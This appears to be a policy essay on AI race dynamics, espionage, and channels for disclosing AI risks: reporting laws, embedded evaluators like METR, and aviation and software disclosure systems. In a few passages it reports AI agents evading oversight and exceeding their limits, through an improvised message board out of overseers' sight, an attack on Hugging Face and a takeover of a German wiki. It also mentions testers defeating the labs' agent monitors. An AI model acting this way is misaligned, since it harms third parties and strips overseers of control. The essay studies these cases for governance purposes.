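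In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en) = 1. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 10% chance of disaster. The added risk offsets the gain, so both teams stay completely safe.

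In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability, c, and chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), which is c/2 in this example. Weak teams know they are weak and take big risks to make up for it. The average chance of disaster is one in three.

In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage over the runner-up. With e = 1, the runner-up drops all its precautions, so the leader can maintain only as much safety as its advantage allows. The average chance of disaster rises to five in twelve.

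| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Learning about each other makes the close race much more dangerous and the uneven one safe. With these numbers, it makes a race safer whenever the runner-up has less than half the leader's capability, which happens in half of all races. Races still become more dangerous on average, because an advantage above 1 cannot make the leader more than completely safe, whereas a narrow advantage leads it to give up some safety.

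Labs already know a good deal about their own models, so a leak from one to another cannot move them from the first column to the last. The relevant change is from 33% to 42%, and it depends on the numbers chosen. If e and µ are both 0.5, sharing information lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. With five teams and the original values of e and µ, the risk is about 67% whether or not they share information. The number of competitors can therefore matter more than what they know about one another.

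The model leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. Teams choose their level of safety once and cannot make a deal or respond to what a rival does later. The model also leaves out anyone outside the race who could act on the news, such as a regulator who could step in or a water utility that could repair its systems. It therefore includes the harm that information does among competitors but none of the good that an early warning could do.

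### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete, and the chance that the first wins depends on the gap between their scores, k₁ and k₂:

Chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The new variable, m, is decisiveness, meaning how reliably the state with the better score wins. If state 1 is ahead by 0.3, it wins 65% of the time when m is 2 and 95% of the time when m is 10.

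Public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In the main example, the two are equally risky when m, which measures decisiveness, is about 6. Below that, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer. Cutting corners gains little when luck matters a lot. As luck grows more important, two states that know they are evenly matched soon become more careful, while a state that knows only that its own capability is low keeps taking risks for longer.

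Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. This is a problem for anyone who wants openness to provide warnings about AI, because openness would do the least harm early on, but the most alarming capabilities will probably appear late, when a small lead could decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of states relying on claims they cannot check. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the true numbers, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest, credible figures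 might have prevented this race. But the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, continuing after it knew it was ahead, so the mistake explains only part of the buildup.

A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* raised a related objection to secrecy. The leader in a race can use its advantage to work on safety only if it knows it is ahead. Without information about its rival, the cautious assumption is that the rival is at least as far along. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

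The essay argues against spying. It claims that spies narrow the leader's advantage, increase hostility and tell competitors more about one another, all of which raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It acknowledges that a narrower gap is not always worse. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a bitter rival that is far behind may see recklessness as its only chance, and would be more careful if the race were closer. The essay still argues that the added hostility would outweigh this benefit.

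### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several competitors supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies that care only about profit would slow down without government pressure.

In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, within a range from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may settle into either, depending on what each expects the other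 to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, which corresponds to the public lag. Restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. For example, if both firms have agreed to work at half speed and one switches to full speed, that firm is ahead by a month and a half of full-speed work after a three-month delay. After nine months, the top of Kokotajlo's range for the public lag, it is ahead by four and a half months.

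This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result, and the difference comes from timing. Their teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them towards risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, so a firm that expects to be seen has less reason to start. Leaks could therefore help labs that are trying to hold back together, provided that the leaks are quick and rivals believe them. If labs have no shared understanding that they will hold back, Armstrong and colleagues' warning is more relevant.

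### Deterrence through mutual spying

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that leaky AI projects may help keep the peace between great powers. If only one country had superintelligence (AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), that country might dominate all others, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would feel threatened either way, so they would try to stop the project before it finished.

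Rival states would have the means to sabotage an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in iPhones or the workplace messaging app Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state that learned what to attack could secretly spoil a training run, then openly hack a data centre or its power supply, and finally fire missiles at it. Burying data centres would make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A government that expects its project to be wrecked has little reason to race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

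Too much security could therefore be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, though they would still keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this is a narrow target, because security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other.

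The main reply is that states may not see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that chips and data centres are fairly easy to monitor, but a better training method may leave no outward sign. US officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. China might also buy a large number of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, and the United States might attack because it mistook the purchase for a rush to build superintelligence. Each side could fear that the other was about to strike, and decide to strike first. Spying might also be easier for China, since Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. A spy who can check a project's progress can often steal from it too.

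Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and that states would have more reason to panic if they could not see each other's projects at all. They recommended that states discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, particularly handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, and that they gradually replace spying with inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested that an AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing the owner's code.

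That answer is a better argument for inspections than for leaky labs. A rival government might learn from gossip or a newspaper story that a project is close to success, but not how to stop it without violence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack. A government with only an alarming rumour would then have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing, so it might be safer with a reliable inspector's report.

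### A prize that anyone can steal

Poor security might also calm a race by making it less profitable. *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a short forum post, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as a lab trained it, nobody could make money or gain military power by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be enormous. Jordan concludes that better security might make racing more attractive.

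Jordan also gives the best evidence against his own argument. He thinks governments could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion to build AGI. He says he cannot explain this.

One possible explanation is that a company can make its money before thieves catch up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $300 million a month while it has no equal, but only $50 million a month once copies appear. If someone steals it after one month, it earns $850 million in its first year, $150 million less than it cost to train. If the theft takes three months, it earns $1.35 billion, $350 million more than it cost to train. A thief also needs computers to run the model and customers willing to buy from a thief. Theft would have to be very fast and very common before investors lost interest.

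Governments may be even harder to discourage, because a country that fears being without AGI has a reason to build it even if others will copy it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, Jordan's argument amounts to lowering e, since losing matters less if the loser can take a copy. Cutting e from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example lowers the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. But if *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is right that spying makes rivals more hostile, the thefts would also raise e again.

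Jordan deliberately leaves out misuse, and says the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about it. If every lab's models are easy to steal, criminals can also get one capable of attacking water treatment plants. He suggests that companies might see this danger and decide not to build such a model. That would take a good deal of foresight, and these companies would already have failed to secure their existing models.

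### Do rivals have speed in reserve?

The early space race offers some evidence that a rival's breakthrough can make a country move much faster. In the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other was working on a satellite, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the delayed American programme a priority again, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. By the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget.

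The Americans knew about the Soviet satellite programme but hurried their own only after the Soviets publicly succeeded. Stalin likewise began his crash atomic bomb programme after Hiroshima, although his spies had reported on the American project earlier. A spectacular demonstration may therefore speed up a race more than quiet knowledge of a rival's work does. If so, warning officials about a dangerous capability could affect a lab's rivals less than launching a product that amazed the world. But these are only two cases, and in both the demonstration also removed any doubt that the technology could work.

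*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to a competitor's risk-taking. Paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

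The experimenters expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns in the 338 participants' choices. In the fullest version of their analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less certain.

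This supports the fear that a lab will cut corners when it sees a competitor doing so. But the researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed, so it needs confirming. Every player could also see the opponent's moves, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made people safer. An unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas a disaster in an AI race could hurt both sides.

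Kokotajlo's argument would be strongest if labs were already taking no precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take none when µ is close to zero, so information can't make them less careful. The labs do not seem to have reached that point. OpenAI paused development after the Hugging Face attack and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which a company going as fast as it could would not have done. But its executives had also reportedly put the schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring, and news that a competitor was about to overtake the company would have added to the pressure to hurry.

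## Ways to disclose on purpose, and how they have worked

In a race, the harm from news of a lab's progress depends partly on who hears it. A leak to a newspaper reaches rivals along with everyone else. A company, employee or outside assessor using an official channel can tell a regulator first, leave out the methods and give defenders time to prepare.

By late 2026, several channels existed for deliberate disclosure about AI. California, New York and the European Union had passed reporting laws, outside assessors had inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies had reported a dangerous discovery to the US government. Aviation and software security have had disclosure systems for decades.

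| Channel | Who tells whom, and what | How fast | Who can hold things back | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, company reports | Company tells a state office about serious incidents and risks from internal use | 15 days for most incidents; about every three months for internal use | The state keeps reports confidential | Not needed |
| SB 53, whistleblowing | Safety staff tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers about catastrophic risks | No deadline | The employee chooses what to say | Ban on retaliation |
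| New York's RAISE Act | Company tells a state office about safety incidents | 72 hours | The state and the company | No special protection for staff |
| EU AI Act, company reports | Company tells the EU's AI Office about serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The AI Office must respect trade secrets | Not needed |
| EU AI Act, whistleblowing | Workers tell the AI Office about breaches of the Act | A reply usually within three months | The worker chooses what to say | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation |
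| Embedded evaluators | Assessors tell the public what they conclude about risk | No fixed deadline | The company can redact | An agreement with the company |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots and others tell NASA about mistakes and near misses | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA removes identities | Confidentiality and relief from penalties |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | The finder tells the software's maker, then the public | Often 90 days | Nobody, once the deadline passes | Mostly custom |

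### What the laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Companies usually have 15 days to report an incident, but if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

Few incidents are serious enough that a company must report them, and the Hugging Face breach fell short of the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A company must also report a theft of weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the company has to report it only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

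The rule on internal use is more useful for early warning, because it applies before a model's release. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. A company could announce a model before the next report is due. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and if reports are due every 91 days, there is only a 46% chance that one falls due in a 42-day period. The public doesn't see these reports either, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents that names no companies.

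SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company and monthly updates on the company's response. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and overhears something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't include reporters or outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had dealt with METR, an outside evaluator, as part of his job, and the law does not clearly protect such conversations.

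New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies less time to report than California does and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Employees must rely on the state's general labour law for protection when they disclose, and that law covers substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal acts.

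The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

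European protection for whistleblowers is the broadest in force. It covers contractors and former employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. People who go to the press keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an encrypted website since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use the website, but European law can do little to stop a Californian employer from firing them.

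The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in American whistleblower protection. It would protect anyone working for an AI company who told managers, federal officials or Congress about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also cover reports of security weak enough to let someone steal the technology, so it would encourage warnings about leaks as well as models. Employees dismissed for making such reports could win back their jobs and receive double their lost pay, and they could not sign these rights away in a contract. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of its session in early January 2027.

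All of these laws rely on company staff to recognise a danger and report it honestly, and none of them places an independent expert inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a company is similar to that of its staff. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

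Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They also publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

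METR's list of its work includes two earlier, shorter visits, in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses at both companies, and OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems. A leak could hardly have revealed these weaknesses, since no employee knew about them.

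METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too vague to provide much evidence about overall risk.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. SE Gyges says a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

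Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The case of Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, shows how such arrangements can fail. She lost her job in 2012 after seven months, and claimed that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank, which they denied. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The public learned of the weakness in this official channel through a leak, when reporters broadcast some of the recordings in 2014. The recordings led to a Senate hearing on whether supervisors were too deferential to the banks they examined. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and works under an agreement instead.

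Money can compromise an evaluator too. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, and raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but argues that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic noted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

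A company can also decline to submit a model for outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the best test of embedded evaluation so far. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, the capability that many people in this debate fear most.

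METR's staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

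METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One main piece of evidence was a score combining the results of many tests, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

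METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An employee who leaked that figure would have been honest but badly misleading, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the result. METR, by contrast, could compare the poll with the test scores and treat it as very weak evidence.

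The assessment also corrected the company's own account. Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a warning threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company had passed two overall. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

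Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review 113 days after that date. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models.

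Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of progress in methods, details of what was holding research back, and forecasts. METR could say that a redaction mattered and roughly what it covered, but wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

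Some of those redactions are easy to defend. If Anthropic had found a quicker way to train models, a paragraph about it could have helped a competitor a great deal. But neither the public nor legislators can tell a redaction that protects a method from one that hides something embarrassing. The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something was no reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

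Byrne's request would let people check METR's work without giving Anthropic's competitors the same access. SB 53 does something similar for the safety plans that companies must publish. A company may black out trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. If METR's redactions followed the same rule and a court or regulator could inspect the originals, companies would have to be much more careful about what they called a secret.

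### Broken cryptography

A month later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

The companies had already told the US government. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies had announced the discoveries and urged everyone to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

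Defenders could act on this warning without learning what was wrong, which is an unusual advantage. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing which of the old ones the models had weakened. The companies therefore named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. But knowing which algorithms were weakened would help a bank that can't replace everything at once decide what to replace first.

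The government was unclear about how urgent the flaws were. The three agencies said in their joint announcement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

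They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long they waited to tell the government, or how long the government then waited to tell the public. They say they reported promptly, which may well be true, but outsiders would want to check that claim most.

The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The public learned of the request from reporters, even though the companies and the government had been using an official channel for some time.

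Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause could leave defenders ignorant of flaws that someone else was finding. The two labs' experience supports her, because they found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a third company with a similar model may not be far behind. But a small team is less likely to leak an attack, and a leaked attack would work against millions of systems during the years that full replacement will take. Whether slowing the research would be safer probably depends on how far ahead the two companies are, which neither they nor the NSA has made public.

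The NSA also has mixed motives when a lab discloses a discovery to it, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue from Microsoft for years. In this case it warned the public, and the labs had a say in what to disclose. But a future discovery might be more useful to the agency as a weapon. A lab that told only the NSA would then have given a government the capability without warning anyone else.

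### Reports from people who made the mistake

On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction for landing near Washington and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such errors the following year, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received around two million reports, with about 100,000 a year in recent years.

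A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The mistake must be unintentional, the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years, and the relief does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts read the report, may call the pilot with questions, then remove identifying details and return the identifying slip. They put the rest in a public database and alert airlines, manufacturers or the FAA if something looks urgent.

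The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them. But they include near misses, which the AI laws mostly don't cover. OpenAI's agents were using their improvised message board for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. An engineer who noticed it in May could have filed a report like a pilot's, and other labs could have checked whether their own agents were doing the same.

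An AI version would need a host that neither the labs nor their regulators control, with staff who understand the technology. Pilots mostly fear the FAA, but AI researchers fear their employers, so a government promise of leniency would not be enough, and a law would have to stop companies from punishing employees who file reports. Concealing the source of a report would also be harder. A report about a misread chart could come from any of thousands of crews, but there are only a handful of AI labs, and other researchers could often guess which one a report described. The host might have to combine several reports before publishing anything, which would delay publication.

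### Software flaws and the deadline

When security researchers find a flaw in someone else's program and tell only the company that could repair it, the company may choose to do nothing for years. But if the researchers publish the flaw at once, criminals can use it before a repair exists.

The usual compromise, coordinated disclosure, is to tell the company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, generally allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw by then, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that people can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days.

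Project Zero reported 376 flaws under this system between 2019 and 2021. The makers fixed 351 of them, or 93%, and said they would not fix 14, while the other 11 remained unfixed. In 2021 the average fix took 52 days, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

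In July 2025 the team began trying an approach closer to what a lab might do. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes only the product's name and the date the deadline expires. Users learn that a problem exists, while attackers get very little help.

Disclosing a flaw can help attackers even when the details are withheld, as happened in 2008 with one in the internet's address system. Dan Kaminsky, who found it, worked with the main software companies in secret for months. They released fixes together on 8 July, and he asked other researchers not to speculate until he explained the flaw in August. One of them publicly guessed most of it, and a security company that knew the details then accidentally confirmed them, 13 days after the fixes came out. Attack tools followed within days. The labs that found the cryptographic weaknesses have also revealed roughly where to look, and those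 weaknesses will take much longer than 13 days to fix.

A disclosure deadline for AI would work best when an evaluator finds a fault that the lab can repair, such as a way for agents to escape monitoring. The evaluator would tell the lab, then publish a description of the fault after an agreed period, whether or not the lab had repaired it. Current agreements give companies power over what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, with no public limit on its length.

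The weaknesses that a dangerous capability exploits may take a long time to fix. If Ostrey's model could break into water plants, the lab could restrict the model in a day, but the plants might need a year to replace their controllers. Publishing after 90 days would expose the slowest plants, but they would have little reason to hurry if the lab never published. A workable rule might set one deadline for announcing that the capability exists and a later one for releasing the technical details.

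### What labs should say about internal models

The laws say little about what belongs in a report on internal use. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill that gap with questions about what internal models can do, how staff use them, how the company guards against mistakes, and who is in charge. Some of the questions are quite specific:

- For how long do internal models usually work without a human steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days?
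- How much of the work that changes the company's training systems does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to make a model fool its own monitors, and did it succeed?
- Roughly how many employees can use the model, and how senior are they?

If a regulator had asked OpenAI the first three questions in June 2026, it might have learned about the weaknesses that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the company might also have given reassuring answers in good faith, because the people handling the early alerts did not recognize their importance.

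Charnock and colleagues classify models as internal based on what they do, even if the public can also use them. Under their definition, a company that has a model design its successor should still report that use if customers can use the model too. The researchers acknowledge that publishing only summaries and sending regulators the rest won't help a company whose practices are themselves alarming, because the regulator will be alarmed too.

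Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator who might publish what they say, and a company may stop inviting an evaluator who embarrasses it. METR noted that it could lose access in future because it is willing to criticise redactions. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove much of the pressure on them not to criticise companies, though it could not make anyone speak candidly to them.

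The recipient can also leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, someone searched its public systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. But an evaluator with access to several labs would be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose all of their secrets. Evaluators could lower this risk by working on the companies' own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and taking away only their conclusions. A state office that collects reports from every major lab would need security strong enough for such a target, which an emergency-management agency may never have had to provide.

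### Whether companies would disclose without leaks

A company deciding whether to report something embarrassing will consider how likely it is to come out anyway. Suppose disclosure would cost it D, through lost sales, bad publicity and help to rivals. If it stays silent and the truth comes out, it pays D and an extra penalty P, made up of fines, lawsuits and lost trust. If q is the chance that the truth comes out, silence costs q × (D + P) on average. A company that cared only about money would therefore disclose when

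q > D / (D + P)

If D is $100 million and the penalty P is $300 million, the company discloses when the chance of exposure is above 25%. Suppose leaks, victims and outside researchers together make that chance 40%. If the company then tightens secrecy enough to cut it to 10%, it stays silent unless the penalty rises above $900 million.

The highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. With no other penalty, the company would disclose only if the chance of exposure were above 99%. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, which would lower that threshold to about 6%. These calculations leave out conscience, and people at the labs care about more than money. They also count exposure as equally bad whenever it happens, although a company might accept being found out in two years if silence let it win a race this year.

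The record from 2026 fits this fairly well. OpenAI reported the cryptographic flaws to the government without any known leak forcing it to. The flaws were in other people's mathematics. Finding them reflected well on OpenAI, and another lab might have announced them first. Its agents' takeover of a German wiki reflected badly on OpenAI, which confirmed it only after Reuters had the story. METR corrected Anthropic's August report without relying on a leak, but it could do so only because Anthropic let it see the private version.

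Disclosure works in aviation and software security without leaks because people have other reasons to act. Pilots who report problems gain protection from penalties, and a software company knows that the researcher who found a flaw will publish it on day 90. These incentives are weaker for AI companies, because the law mostly doesn't require them to report near misses and evaluators can't publish everything they find. Embedded evaluators make it more likely that problems are exposed, without giving rivals the lab's methods. If their access were secure, a lab could guard its secrets more closely with less harm to the public. At present the company can withdraw that access, although an evaluator who loses it can say so publicly.
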